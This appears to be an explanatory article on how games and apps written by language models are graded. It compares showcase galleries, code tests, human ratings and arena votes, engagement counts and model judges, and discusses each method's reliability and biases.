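# Subjective and objective grading of games and apps written by language models

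## What is being graded, and why ordinary code tests are not enough

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write whole games, web pages and small applications from a request in plain English. Much of this output is interactive software, whose quality shows only when someone uses it. Companies that sell the models, researchers who compare them and customers who choose between them all need to tell good results from bad ones. Some ask players to rate or vote on the results. Others show screenshots to a second model, have a model play the game, or write a program that reads the game's internal state while it runs.

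People usually sort grading methods into two kinds. Subjective grading depends on an assessor's opinion of quality. Objective grading applies a stated rule to observable facts, so that anyone who applies the rule gets the same result. Both are used to grade a build, which is one finished, runnable piece of software that a model makes in response to one task.

### A space game and its gallery

Much grading is informal: someone publishes a build and other people look at it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.1, which it released to developers on 13 November 2025 with the announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025). An accompanying gallery showed small programs the model had written from brief prompts, including a space game from a prompt of three open-ended sentences. The game looked polished, played well and had tolerable sound.

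A programmer who sets every new model a similar task tried to get the same result. Several dozen attempts with OpenAI's prompt, spread over several models and settings, produced nothing close. GPT-5.1 dependably returned a clone of the old arcade game *Asteroids*, often with a glaring fault or two, poor sound and one or two enemy ships that barely fought back. In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and replaced the gallery's programs with new ones from the same prompts. The new space game was much simpler than the old one and, in the programmer's opinion, much like the failed attempts. (That is one person's eye, and the programmer knew which game came from where.)

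The programmer found no explanation for the original game. The obvious guess is that it was hand-picked. OpenAI had been open about this practice in August 2025, when its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) described a set of single-prompt demos as "fun, cherry-picked examples".

Anyone can play a single build on display and find its merits and faults. The build is evidence that the model can reach that standard at least once, but it gives no information about how often. If a fraction *p* of attempts come out that well, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a hundred and 300 attempts, that chance is about 95%. The programmer's failures don't determine the rate either, because a model that succeeds one time in twenty will still fail 36 times in a row about 16% of the time.

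### From a prompt to a build

Besides retries, a gallery leaves out the work behind each attempt, which varies just as much because models now seldom write a game in one go. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with tools. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) defines coding agents by a loop in which the model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it. The shell tool that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.1 is a small example. The model proposes a command, the developer's software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. The software that gives a model tools and runs its steps is called a harness. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are examples.

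For a game, the tools can include a browser. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4 with a turn-based tactical role-playing game built on the Phaser framework. According to the framework's developer (Phaser, 2026), the agent wrote code, tried the game in a browser, and reworked the interface, combat and visual style over several rounds, while an image generator supplied the characters.

The agent's own checking can fail, though. Willison (2026) described an August session in which Codex reviewed screenshots of the game it was writing and still delivered raccoons with huge black spheres on them. Willison asked why the spheres were there, then told Codex to fix them, and it did. A grade of the repaired game therefore reflects Willison's two prompts as well as the model's work.

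A game can take far more effort. *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) on why every new model seems to arrive with a game, traced the making of *Neon Palms*, a three-dimensional city that players can drive around. Claude Opus 5.5 built it over three days in September 2026, in eleven rounds and 69 agent runs, with up to six agents working at once. The work cost about $1,512 at list prices. The showcase video used a later version with small visual repairs and a special display mode, while the benchmark the project came from still recorded many errors. The video shows the driving, but not the errors, the repairs or the work that went into the game.

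In *Vibecode Benchmarks*, Senko Rašić asks successive models to write the same four games: a small real-time strategy game, Minesweeper, a block-building world in the style of *Minecraft*, and a flight simulator. Visitors can play each build or read its source. Many entries list the harness, and some list cost and time. Claude Opus 5 built the flight simulator in 90 minutes for $24 in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 built it in 46 minutes for $11 in September. The only 2026 entries for Minesweeper come from two small models, presumably because the game no longer distinguishes between the large ones.

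Giving every model the same games makes the comparison fairer than a launch gallery, but the harnesses and later repairs still differ. GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Qwen 3.8 Max in Qwen Code, so a difference between two builds may come from the harness. One entry mentions a bug that the model fixed after a report, and another mentions syntax errors that Rašić repaired by hand. The collection has only one build for each game and model, so it leaves the success rate as uncertain as OpenAI's gallery did. It has no scores, and visitors grade the builds by their own standards.

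### What a code test can settle

Programmers have long tested code by giving it an input and comparing the output with a known answer. To test a sorting function, they might pass it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. For most purposes, a few dozen lists are enough, including an empty one and some with repeated values.

Early coding benchmarks for language models used unit tests of this sort on single functions. SWE-bench then applied the idea to real software repositories. Its tests check that a change fixes the reported bug and leaves working features intact (Chen, Wei and colleagues, *SWE-Game*, 2026).

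Now suppose that the request is for a platform game. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GameCraft-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks for the game engine Godot, write the job as a mapping:

(*s*, *E*) → *G*

The specification *s* is the written statement of what the software must do. The agent develops and runs the game *G* in an environment *E*. *G* succeeds if it launches in *E* and does what *s* requires through observable responses to the player's actions.

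For a sorting function, *s* fixes the right output for every input, but for a platform game it may leave open the layout of the levels, the height of a jump and the look of the hero, so there is no stored answer to compare with. One agent's code may also call the hazard "spike" while another's calls it "trap_03", and a test that looks for "spike" will fail a good game that uses "trap_03". Chen and colleagues therefore require every submission to label its player, its hazards and a few values such as health, so that one test can run on games with quite different code.

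Games are also hard to test because what a game does at a given moment depends on what the player has done so far, and many faults appear only when a player reaches them. Luo and colleagues list dead controls, wrong collisions, enemies that never move, unreachable goals and scenes that become illegible in motion. Parts that work separately can also fail together. 爱范儿 gives the example of a shooter in which the camera turns but the character's heading does not, so the player slides sideways, or in which a bullet meets an enemy without triggering a collision, so the gun has no effect. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a set of 97 tasks in 11 genres, is built on the premise that successful code generation does not by itself yield a playable game.

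Chen and colleagues point out that reaching a game's victory screen proves little if the player got there without the interactions that the specification required. For example, the player may have walked through a door that should have been locked. A test that checks only the ending would miss this error.

Simple tests are still useful as a gate. In *GameCraft-Bench*, a project that doesn't launch scores zero, however good its artwork is. But a game can launch, follow every stated rule and still be tedious, which no input-output test will catch.

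### Three questions inside "subjective or objective"

Someone who calls a grade subjective may be objecting that the criterion concerns the player's experience rather than the program's behaviour, that applying it takes judgement, or that assessors disagree. These problems often occur together, which is probably why people use one word for all three, but they can also occur separately.

*Battle Drones*, a strategy game that Willison made with successive models, shows that a game can have the expected features without being fun to play. Claude Fable 5's version already had harvesting and combat in the manner of *Command & Conquer*, but Willison did not enjoy it. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026) describes how Willison asked Claude Opus 5.5 to "Make it a LOT more fun" and got a much more enjoyable game. Both versions might well have passed a checklist of features.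 Willison also observes more broadly that models had been able to make things that look like games for some time before they could make games worth playing.

Scoring a criterion about experience does not always require the scorer's judgement. People can vote on whether a game is fun, and anyone who recounts the votes will get the same total. OpenAI had testers compare web front ends from GPT-5 side by side with those from its earlier model o3, and they preferred GPT-5's 70% of the time. That figure comes from counting the testers' opinions of those pages, and other people's preferences may differ.

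Conversely, scores that look purely mechanical also depend on judgement. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, which is graded by tests, but left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not pass reliably on its own machines. People also choose the weights in a combined score. Luo and colleagues give art and presentation 35% of the total and core mechanics 15%. In its construction tasks, *SWE-Game* gives visual quality as a whole 15% and the rest to mechanics, content and other components that programs can largely check. A game that looks good but has broken rules will score much higher under the first set of weights than the second, and no measurement could show which set is correct.

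Whether a spike hurts the player is a yes-or-no question about a game's behaviour, but people and models can get it wrong by eye, since a game may draw its spikes properly and still let the player walk through them unharmed. Chen and colleagues had people label 1,200 behaviours in 100 agent-built games as correct or defective, then compared two automatic graders with those labels. A model that watched video reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and defective cases) of about 78% and missed roughly a quarter of the defects. Programs that inspected the running game reached about 93%. The gap might be different for a person watching the same video.

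Assessors can agree or disagree on either sort of question. Hardly anyone would defend the black spheres on the raccoons, although no rule forbade them. Agreement also depends on how many grades assessors must choose between. *WebGameBench* (2026) uses a model to play browser games and report whether they meet their specifications. The model's verdicts match people's reasonably well on whether a game is usable, but less well when there are three grades of quality. In May 2026 the best of 14 configurations produced usable games 76.9% of the time and excellent ones 20.2% of the time. The 20.2% figure is less reliable because it depends on the three-grade verdicts.

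Reliability is the usual name for this kind of agreement between repeated or independent assessments of the same build. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. If ten people watch a clip in which the player never touches the spikes, and all ten call the spikes deadly, their reliability is perfect, but they may all be wrong because the clip doesn't show what happens on contact.

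### The methods side by side

A model judge scores a build from its code, screenshots or video without operating it. A testing agent is a model that operates the build and reports whether it meets the specification. An executable check is a program that runs the build and tests a condition on its state, with no model in the scoring. Any assessor may use a rubric, a list of criteria that are scored separately before a formula combines the scores.

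Benchmarks mix these freely. *GameCraft-Bench* replays a recorded sequence of inputs on a build and gives frames from the resulting video to a model judge with a rubric. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), with 47 browser games, tells the agent before it starts which parts of the game's state the checks will read. Chen and colleagues compared ten game benchmarks from 2026 on whether each tests running behaviour deterministically, so that the same build always gets the same verdict. Four do, five do not, and *GameXpert-Bench* does in only some of its tracks.

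| Method | Who or what judges | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery or showcase | Any visitor | One build, or a video of it | Failed attempts, cost, human help |
| Input-output test | A program | Returned values | Nearly everything that happens during play |
| Human rating or vote | Players or testers | Their own play, or a recording | Faults in parts they never reach |
| Model judge | A model that does not operate the build | Code, screenshots, video | Behaviour that leaves no visible trace |
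| Testing agent | A model that operates the build | Whatever it meets while playing | Long, random or multi-session behaviour |
| Executable check | A program | The state of the running build | Fun, looks, and any fault that no condition covers |
| Contest or measured result | A scoring rule | Points, wins, time survived | Qualities that do not affect the result |

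## Human ratings, votes and playing time

People can grade a build by scoring it, by voting between it and another build, or by playing it while a server records how long they stay and whether they press "like". Unlike scores and votes, which are opinions, a record of play shows how people behaved, and someone still has to decide how that behaviour relates to quality.

### Scores on a scale

Game jams, contests in which people make games to a theme and a deadline, use scores to rank entries. *AI Browser Game Jam 4* (2026), held on the indie games site itch.io, drew 126 entries in August 2026. Over the next two weeks, people gave 1,034 ratings to 124 of them, with separate marks for fun, graphics, audio, theme, use of AI and the game overall. The winner, *Plug & Prosper*, came first in every category except fun, where it came eleventh. The third-placed game came 52nd for fun, so these raters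 evidently did not treat "best overall" and "most fun" as the same thing.

The median game in the jam had only seven ratings. The winner scored 4.100 from ten people. *Last Call* tied for fourth with 3.857 from seven, and would have come first if one of those seven had given it two more stars.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues collected scores much more carefully in *AAAWorld* (November 2026). In their benchmark, a model is given the name of a commercial game and has to build an original browser game with the same core mechanics, in 3D or something close to it. A rater reads a description of the commercial game, watches a video of it and plays the build, then scores how much of the commercial game's quality the build attains, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. According to the scale's written anchors, a score below 50 means the build is clearly worse than similar games, 50 to 74 means it is recognisable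 and playable but has clear gaps, and 75 or more means it is close to the commercial game within the limits of a single scene.

The rater also grades four dimensions from S (best) to D:

- stability, or whether the game runs without crashes and interruptions
- playability, which covers the core gameplay and the controls
- visual quality
- interactive feedback, or how clearly the game responds to what the player does.

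The grades, from S down to D, are worth 25, 16.7, 8.3, 4.2 and 0 points, and these points are added up to give a second overall score. Moving from A to S earns twice as many points as moving from D to C.

More than 1,000 people volunteered. The team interviewed applicants with gaming experience, gave them a trial session, and kept those who could support their ratings with specific things they had noticed in play. These 63 people rated 979 builds in random order, without knowing which model or harness had made them. A statistical screen removed 342 ratings that were far from what the other ratings predicted, leaving 11,794, with at least ten for every build. Removing them changed the average score by only 0.06 points.

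Because raters gave both an overall score and four grades, Zhou and colleagues could estimate how much each dimension counted. They compared builds made for the same task. With the other grades held equal, one extra point for playability went with 1.74 extra points overall. The figure was 1.14 for visual quality, 0.74 for interactive feedback and 0.66 for stability. As shares of the total, that is about 41% for playability and 27% for visuals. The weights in *GameCraft-Bench* lean the other way, towards art and presentation. (Stability may count for little here because builds that failed to start never reached a rater.)

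A person who enjoyed a game may grade it higher on everything, so the team split each build's raters into two halves and used one half's grades to predict the other half's overall scores. Playability still mattered most, but its figure fell from 1.74 to 1.01. Part of that drop probably comes from raters' general impressions affecting all their grades, and part comes from the extra noise of having fewer raters. The practical difference is also modest, since builds that played well but looked poor scored only 1.6 points higher, relative to others for the same task, than builds that looked good but played poorly.

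### How many raters a score needs

*AAAWorld*'s measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the builds rather than from who happened to rate them. For the average of about 12 raters (12.05, to be exact) Zhou and colleagues report 0.727. The rest of the arithmetic here is a calculation from those two figures, using the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to predict how reliability changes with the number of raters. If *r*ₖ is the reliability of an average over *k* raters, the reliability of a single rater is

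*r*₁ = *r*ₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*r*ₖ) = 0.727 / (12.05 − 11.05 × 0.727) ≈ 0.18

So less than a fifth of the variation in single ratings comes from the builds. The rest comes from harsh and lenient raters, differences in taste, and whatever happened to each player in that session. The formula also runs in the other direction:

*r*ₖ = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

If the game jam's raters agreed as well as *AAAWorld*'s screened raters did, five raters would give a reliability of about 0.52, and seven, the jam's median, about 0.61. Reaching 0.9 would take about 41 raters per build, or some 40,000 ratings for 979 builds, more than three times as many as the team collected.

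Comparing models needs less than this, because each model's score is an average over many builds. On the 30 tasks in the easiest tier, GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.6 (95% interval 44.8 to 48.6) and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.9. The choice of raters can still matter. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for each rater's leniency and used medians instead of means, Astra's lead on the easy tasks fell from 5.7 points to 3.0, which could be chance (p = 0.137). Its lead in the middle tier fell from 9.2 to 7.0 but remained clear.

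### Votes between two builds

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) has designers choose between two web pages instead of scoring each one, because one person's 60 can be another person's 80. A harsh judge and a lenient judge who would give the pages different scores can still choose the same page.

Most public rankings turn such votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trace to papers from 1929 and 1952. It gives every competitor *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that

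P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

A computer then looks for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. DesignArena's *Methodology*, from a site where people vote on designs made by AI, converts each strength to a rating *R* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*). That is the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess, and on it the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, then 10^(−100/400) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64, so A should win 64% of the votes. With a lead of 400 points, A should win ten votes for every one it loses, or 91%. Testers preferred GPT-5's web front ends over o3's 70% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 147 points for GPT-5.

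These rating gaps are very uncertain when there are few votes. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is roughly 55% to 73%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 30 to 175 points.

The model can also rank competitors that never met, through shared opponents, but it assumes that one number describes a competitor's strength on every task. *AAAWorld* ranks 11 models this way, deriving wins from raters' scores rather than votes. Only 37 of the 55 possible pairs had tasks in common. In the full ranking, GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5, at 1,685 to 1,657. On a separate set of 15 tasks, the order reverses, with Opus 5.5 at 1,571 and Astra at 1,428.

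*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate when every model had the same number of comparisons, but that otherwise a newer model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results. A company can also exploit noise in the rankings by entering several near-identical models, which gives it several chances for one to land near the top by luck.

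Even a perfect ranking doesn't measure how good each build is. If one build crashes after a minute and the other after two, the second may win the vote, and its maker's rating rises as much as if it had beaten an excellent build from the same opponent. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction. *AAAWorld* is unusual in having both a ladder and a scale with written anchors. Claude Fable 5.2 tops the ladder at 1,789, but its average score from the raters is 48.1, in the band for games clearly worse than similar ones.

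### How the arenas collect votes

The best-known public votes on web software come from Arena, formerly LMArena. In its WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, a visitor typed a request such as "Build a simple chess game", two models each built an app, and the visitor could try both before choosing the better one. WebDev Arena collected more than 80,000 votes. Its successor, Code Arena, launched on 12 November 2025 and also records how each model plans, builds and debugs, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation*. The models stay anonymous until the vote. As of July 2026, the voting buttons appear only after the visitor has previewed both results, but Arena describes no requirement to do more than that, so a visitor could vote after seeing only the two title screens.

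Arena analysed more than 250,000 requests from five months and split its web ranking into seven overlapping categories, including gaming and simulations. Models' ranks differed between categories. In a 2026 snapshot, already out of date, GPT-5.5 was especially strong in games and simulations, while Meta's Muse-Spark did well on marketing sites and consumer products. A model's overall rank therefore depends partly on what visitors ask for, and games were a shrinking share of the requests.

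DesignArena collects more votes from each visitor. Four anonymous models answer one prompt. The visitor compares A with B and C with D, then the two winners, then the two losers, and finally votes in a tie-breaker to settle the full order. Its categories include game development, as Huge Magazine (2026) noted in February. DesignArena counts every vote equally and filters none out, so a visitor with unusual tastes adds five votes to the ranking in one sitting. The main charts leave out models with fewer than 50 comparisons, which is a low threshold given the margin of error on 100 votes. A model usually stays marked as preliminary until it has about 200 comparisons.

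*UI-Bench* used invited experts rather than letting anyone vote. In August 2025 Jung and colleagues gave 30 client briefs to ten commercial tools that build websites and apps from text, producing 300 sites. They then recruited 194 people with professional design, web development or research experience, showed them two sites at a time and asked, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" The two sites were placed left and right at random, with the tools' names hidden. The experts had to view both pages in full screen before voting and could not call a tie.

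A tool called Orchids came first in the 4,075 votes, with a win rate of 67.5%, and Replit came last with 38.9%. Jung and colleagues see a clear separation between the leaders and the rest, but the intervals are wide, and Orchids' interval overlaps with those of every tool except v0 and Replit. Figma Make, in second place, received shortened briefs because it accepts only 500 characters. The result covers only looks and layout, not loading time, accessibility or code quality. The contest included no sites by human designers, so it can't show how the tools compare with professionals.

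### What sways people's judgement

People tend to find an attractive interface easier to use than a plain one that works equally well, which designers call the aesthetic-usability effect. In 1995 Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed people different layouts for a cash machine, and participants' ratings of how usable each layout seemed matched its beauty more closely than its actual ease of use. Noam Tractinsky and colleagues later had people operate a simulated machine, and participants still rated the better-looking layouts as more usable afterwards. Looks also affect trust. In a 2001 Stanford study cited by Jung and colleagues, 46% of people's comments on whether a website was credible mentioned its look and feel.

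Cash machines and websites are not games, but an arena vote after a quick preview seems especially open to this effect, since the voter has little besides appearance to go on. *AAAWorld*'s raters had played the games and gave playability more weight, which is mildly reassuring. The effect is still possible there, because a game's good looks may have raised its playability grade too.

The raters in *AAAWorld* played only briefly, though. The median session lasted 73 seconds, and half of all sessions lasted between 63 and 103 seconds. A minute is enough to notice reversed steering, which one racing game had, but probably not enough to reach a third level, see every enemy type or discover that a strategy game has one unbeatable opening move. A model that put its effort into the first minute of a game would therefore do well under this protocol, even if the game became dull by the fifth.

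A voter may favour whichever build is on the left, and a mediocre game may seem worse straight after a good one. *UI-Bench* and *AAAWorld* both randomise the order, which stops these biases from helping one model more than another, but the biases remain and still make votes less accurate. Suppose a fifth of voters always click on the left, while the others prefer build A 70% of the time. With random placement, A wins 66% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 147 rating points to 115.

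When people can see earlier votes, the order of votes also affects the final score. Jung and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which one early up-vote raised a post's final score by about 25%. This is a good reason to hide running totals, though game galleries seldom do.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. *AAAWorld*'s 63 raters averaged 187 ratings each, so the benchmark reflects the tastes of a small group of keen, articulate players. *UI-Bench* asked each expert for 60 votes, but participation was voluntary and the average was 21, so the most patient experts had the most influence. Jung and colleagues also warn that experts' taste matches ordinary users' only moderately, and that their mostly English-speaking panel may have favoured familiar styles.

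Raters may favour games that they helped to improve. In *AAAWorld*, GPT-6 Astra revised 30 of its builds over three further rounds, once using players' comments and once using automatic test reports. Raters scored the builds revised from comments higher than those revised from test reports, by 8.9 points in the Codex harness and 7.9 in OpenCode. But 159 of the 420 ratings for the builds revised from comments came from people who had commented on earlier versions of the same game. Without such people in either group, the leads fell to 3.7 and 5.0 points. The raters were not told how each build had been revised, but a player who had asked for a clearer timing cue might well recognise it.

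### Counting what players do

Playgama, a company that distributes browser games, doesn't ask for a considered opinion at all. Its AI Game Index covers 4,200 games that developers published on its Sandbox platform between 22 September and 21 October 2026. Feld (2026), in *Playgama launches AI Game Index to rank coding agents*, reports these figures:

| Model | Share of new games | Median likes per 1,000 plays | Median time per play |
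|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 3.8% | 65 | 4 min 58 s |
| Claude Sonnet | 8% | 58 | 3 min 56 s |
| OpenAI Sol | 11% | 58 | 4 min 30 s |
| DeepSeek | 1.6% | 42 | 4 min 32 s |
| Gemini Pro | 1.9% | 40 | 4 min 25 s |
| Claude Opus | 54% | 39 | 4 min 30 s |
| Claude Fable | 3% | 30 | 3 min 45 s |
| Gemini Flash | 1.8% | 30 | 3 min 28 s |

These people chose to play, and they stayed much longer than *AAAWorld*'s raters did. The index is objective in the sense that a server can count seconds and likes exactly, but it is much less clear whether the index measures how well the models make games.

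The rankings by likes and by playing time differ. Claude Sonnet ties for second place on likes but comes sixth on time. The index counts a visit as a play only if it lasts at least 30 seconds, so it misses some of the worst failures, when a game crashes on loading or bores people at once. The groups also differ greatly in size. By the shares in the table, Opus made about 2,270 of the games, Astra about 160 and DeepSeek fewer than 70. The names cover whole families of models, with no version numbers.

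Genre affects playing time as well. The games on Playgama's site include *Tic Tac Pop*, a version of noughts and crosses, and *Danfo Tycoon*, in which the player runs a bus company. A round of the first will probably end sooner than a session of the second, however well each is made. If developers prefer one model for puzzles and another for management games, a difference between genres will appear in the index as a difference between models. Developers who seek out Astra may also be more experienced than those who use the most popular model.

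Who sees a game depends on how it is promoted. Playgama's founder, Dmitry Kachmar, told 80 Level in *Playgama Sandbox Creates a Faster Route From Prototype to Players* (2026) that new games soon start to attract players from across the company's network, and that games which hold people's attention get recommended more often and more widely. Playgama writes in the instructions on its site that "a sandbox doesn't get players on its own" and that a "boost" brings them. Dividing likes by plays corrects for how many people played a game, but not for who they were. Players whom the network sends to a game because they enjoy that kind of game will probably like it more than other players would.

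The index also doesn't measure what a model produces from one request, because a first attempt can appear in the same table as a game that has been through ten rounds of revision. *Playgama launches a suite of tools* (Smith, 2026) describes the cycle that the company is selling, in which an agent publishes a game, studies data on how people play it, improves it and publishes it again.

Playgama has a commercial interest in the ranking. It wants developers to publish on its platform and builds advertising into their games from the first session, and a ranking of famous models attracts attention to both. This may help explain why playing time gets such prominence, though it is no reason to think the counts are false. Developers can also inflate playing time. In August 2026 the Russian games site PlayGround.ru reported on makers of browser games who described earning money by artificially drawing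 out the gameplay. Slow upgrades and repeated levels would raise a game's playing time without making it better.

*AAAWorld* found only a weak link between how long people played a game and its score, with a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is limited evidence about voluntary play, because the raters were doing a job and most of their sessions were about equally short.

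Astrocade, another platform for AI-made games, comes closer to an experiment by showing each new game to a random sample of its players. It counts the plays that last at least 30 seconds, though it may delist a game that fails to engage people in its first day or two. Random exposure removes much of the effect of promotion. To remove the effect of genre as well, a platform would have to ask several models to make the same game and send each new player to one of the builds at random.

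Popularity may not match judged quality. Zwiezen (2026), in *AI-Generated Games Platform Already Has 10 Million Monthly Users*, calls Astrocade's catalogue "AI slop" and adds that millions of people don't seem to care.

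## Models that judge code, screenshots and recordings

The human ratings in *AAAWorld* took 321 hours of active play, and new builds need new ratings. A model judge doesn't need a panel of players, so a team can run it on every new build. But the judge receives only the evidence that other software has collected, and its accuracy depends heavily on what that evidence contains.

### From a running build to a score

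*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, has 1,825 tasks, including games, web applications, simulations and vector drawings. The grading works like this:

1. A program extracts the code from the model's answer and runs it in a browser, with a fixed window size and fixed seeds.
2. A script interacts with the page, and the program takes screenshots before, during and after the interaction.
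3. A judge that can read text and images receives the task, the full answer with its code, the three screenshots and a checklist for that task.
4. The judge scores each of the ten checklist items from 0 to 10.
5. The item scores add up to a total out of 100, and a model's result is its average over the tasks.

A language model drafts each checklist from an example for an online chess game, and people revise the draft. The first item in the example gives 0 points if the core interaction is missing, 5 for basic movement and 10 for the complete rules, including castling and en passant. Four of the ten items change with the task. The other six stay much the same and cover robustness, eye-catching extras, redundant features, engineering quality, visual design and smooth interaction.

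Some of these items can't be checked from the evidence provided. The chess checklist requires a click to produce a response within 100 milliseconds and transitions to last 300 to 500 milliseconds. The judge can't time either from three screenshots, so it has to guess from the code. The Tencent team acknowledges that screenshots may miss long interactions and the finer details of a game's physics.

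### How closely the scores follow people's

The team reports 94.4% consistency between its ranking of models and the one from votes in WebDev Arena. This is not the share of votes that the judge predicts correctly. It compares two ranked lists. If model *i* has rank *a*ᵢ in one list and *b*ᵢ in the other, then

consistency = 1 − Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| / *D*

where *D* is the largest sum that two lists of that length can produce. With twelve models, for example, *D* is 72. If two pairs of neighbours swap places, the differences add up to 4 and the consistency is 94.4%. A random order would score about 34% on average, so the scale starts well above zero.

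Errors on single builds partly cancel out when a benchmark ranks whole models, so the team also checked the judge on individual builds. Front-end engineers scored the output of six models on 280 tasks without seeing the judge's scores. The figures below show, for each type of input, how often Gemini 2.5 Pro put two builds in the same order as the engineers did, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Evidence given to the judge | Pairs in the engineers' order |
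|---|---|
| Screenshots without the answer | 74.94% |
| The answer, with its code, but no screenshots | 79.06% |
| The answer and one screenshot | 87.10% |
| The answer and several screenshots | 90.95% |

Code and pictures complement each other here. The choice of judge also matters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the second judge in *ArtifactsBench*, reached only 71.34% with the same evidence that gave Gemini its best result.

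The two judges also rank Gemini differently. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own builds 56.79 and those of Claude Sonnet 4 55.76. Qwen gave Gemini 71.01 and Claude Sonnet 4 78.86, and also placed Gemini behind Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model. The Tencent team attributes such differences among the top models to the stronger judge's ability to make finer distinctions. Another possibility is that Gemini favours its own builds.

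A similar doubt applies to *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which had 19 models recreate web pages from screen recordings. Kimi-K2.5 was the judge and also came first, with 79.14 points to 78.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't prove favouritism, and in *GameCraft-Bench* the judge, GPT-5.5, ranked a Claude model above itself. A benchmark can test for favouritism by having judge models from several companies score the same builds. Even without favouritism, one judge may give 57 to work that another gives 71, so a published score needs to include the judge's name and version.

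### Splitting "looks polished" into items

Two sensible people can disagree about whether a game "looks polished" without either being wrong. A rubric replaces the phrase with smaller items that are easier to check. Dai and colleagues require each item to concern something visible on the page, test exactly one property and have a yes-or-no answer. For every important element, separate items check whether it is present, in the right place and has the right appearance. A page has between 32 and 248 items, and its score is the share it satisfies.

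For a platform game, "looks polished" might become:

| Item | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|
| All text fits inside the window and no two pieces overlap | Screenshots of every screen |
| Body text is at least 14 pixels high | Code |
| No plain rectangles or default buttons stand in for finished art | Screenshots |
| The screen has no more than three main colours | Screenshots |
| A button changes its appearance within 100 milliseconds of a click | High-speed video, or a program that times it |

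The numbers for text, colours and delay come from the example checklist in *ArtifactsBench*, and the objection to rectangles and default buttons comes from Luo and colleagues.

Some of the numeric items still depend on taste. Somebody decided that three main colours look professional, so a cheerful cartoon game with eight would fail that item while a drab grey one passed. Numeric items also miss other matters of taste, such as whether the parts suit one another, whether the style fits the mood of the game, and whether anyone would want to look at it for an hour. The Tencent checklist still includes "harmonious" colours as a criterion, and a *GameCraft-Bench* rubric includes a coherent art direction. Those are matters of opinion, and it is better to score them as separate items than to treat pixel counts as a measure of them.

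Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no items does make assessors more consistent. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared pairs of web builds from WebDev Arena. They agreed on 65.0% of the pairs without a rubric, 92.0% with a tree of yes-or-no items written by people, and 90.0% with a tree written by a model. Nearly all of the gain came from better agreement on when two builds were equally good. With ties left out, agreement was already 91.3% without a rubric and rose only to 95.5% with one.

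The rubric made the experts' judgments more reliable, but showing that they are valid needs separate evidence. Two people who follow the same rubric may agree perfectly about things that the original arena voters didn't care about. Before they had the rubric, the experts matched those voters on only 53.0% of the pairs.

Rubrics help model judges more in some settings than in others. In *WebDevJudge*, yes-or-no items worked much better than five-point scales when a judge scored one build at a time. When the judge compared two builds, asking which was better worked about as well as giving it criteria. In *WebVR*, scores without a rubric were higher and closer together, which made it harder to tell models apart.

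Good checks also take work to write. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of websites that a simulated user requests over ten turns. GPT-4o drafted its checks, and people then edited 73.4% of them and deleted another 1.7%. A second annotator judged 94.7% of the checks in a sample valid after editing, compared with 90.1% before.

### When the coding agent supplies the recording

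Three screenshots suit a web page better than a game. Luo and colleagues instead use video of gameplay scripted by the coding agent. The agent submits its Godot project with one to ten files of timed key presses and mouse actions, each for a demonstration of up to 20 seconds. The benchmark's software restarts the game for each file, replays the inputs and records the screen. GPT-5.5 then receives two frames per second, up to 40 per recording, and a rubric of up to 24 items that the agent has never seen. It gives each item a score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason.

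The scores from different recordings combine in two ways. For a feature that has to appear only once, such as moving a unit in a strategy game, the best score counts. For a property that should hold throughout, such as readable text, the average counts. If four recordings score 1, 0, 0 and 0 on an item, the item is worth 1 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second. The final score is

Score = *B* × (0.15*M* + 0.35*D* + 0.15*V* + 0.35*A*)

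*B* is 1 if the game launches and at least one input file is readable, and 0 otherwise. The other letters are the average scores for core mechanics, depth of content, functional visuals (whether the player can tell what is happening) and art. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of seven configurations in 2026, scored 41.46 overall, with 55.34 for mechanics and 36.86 for art.

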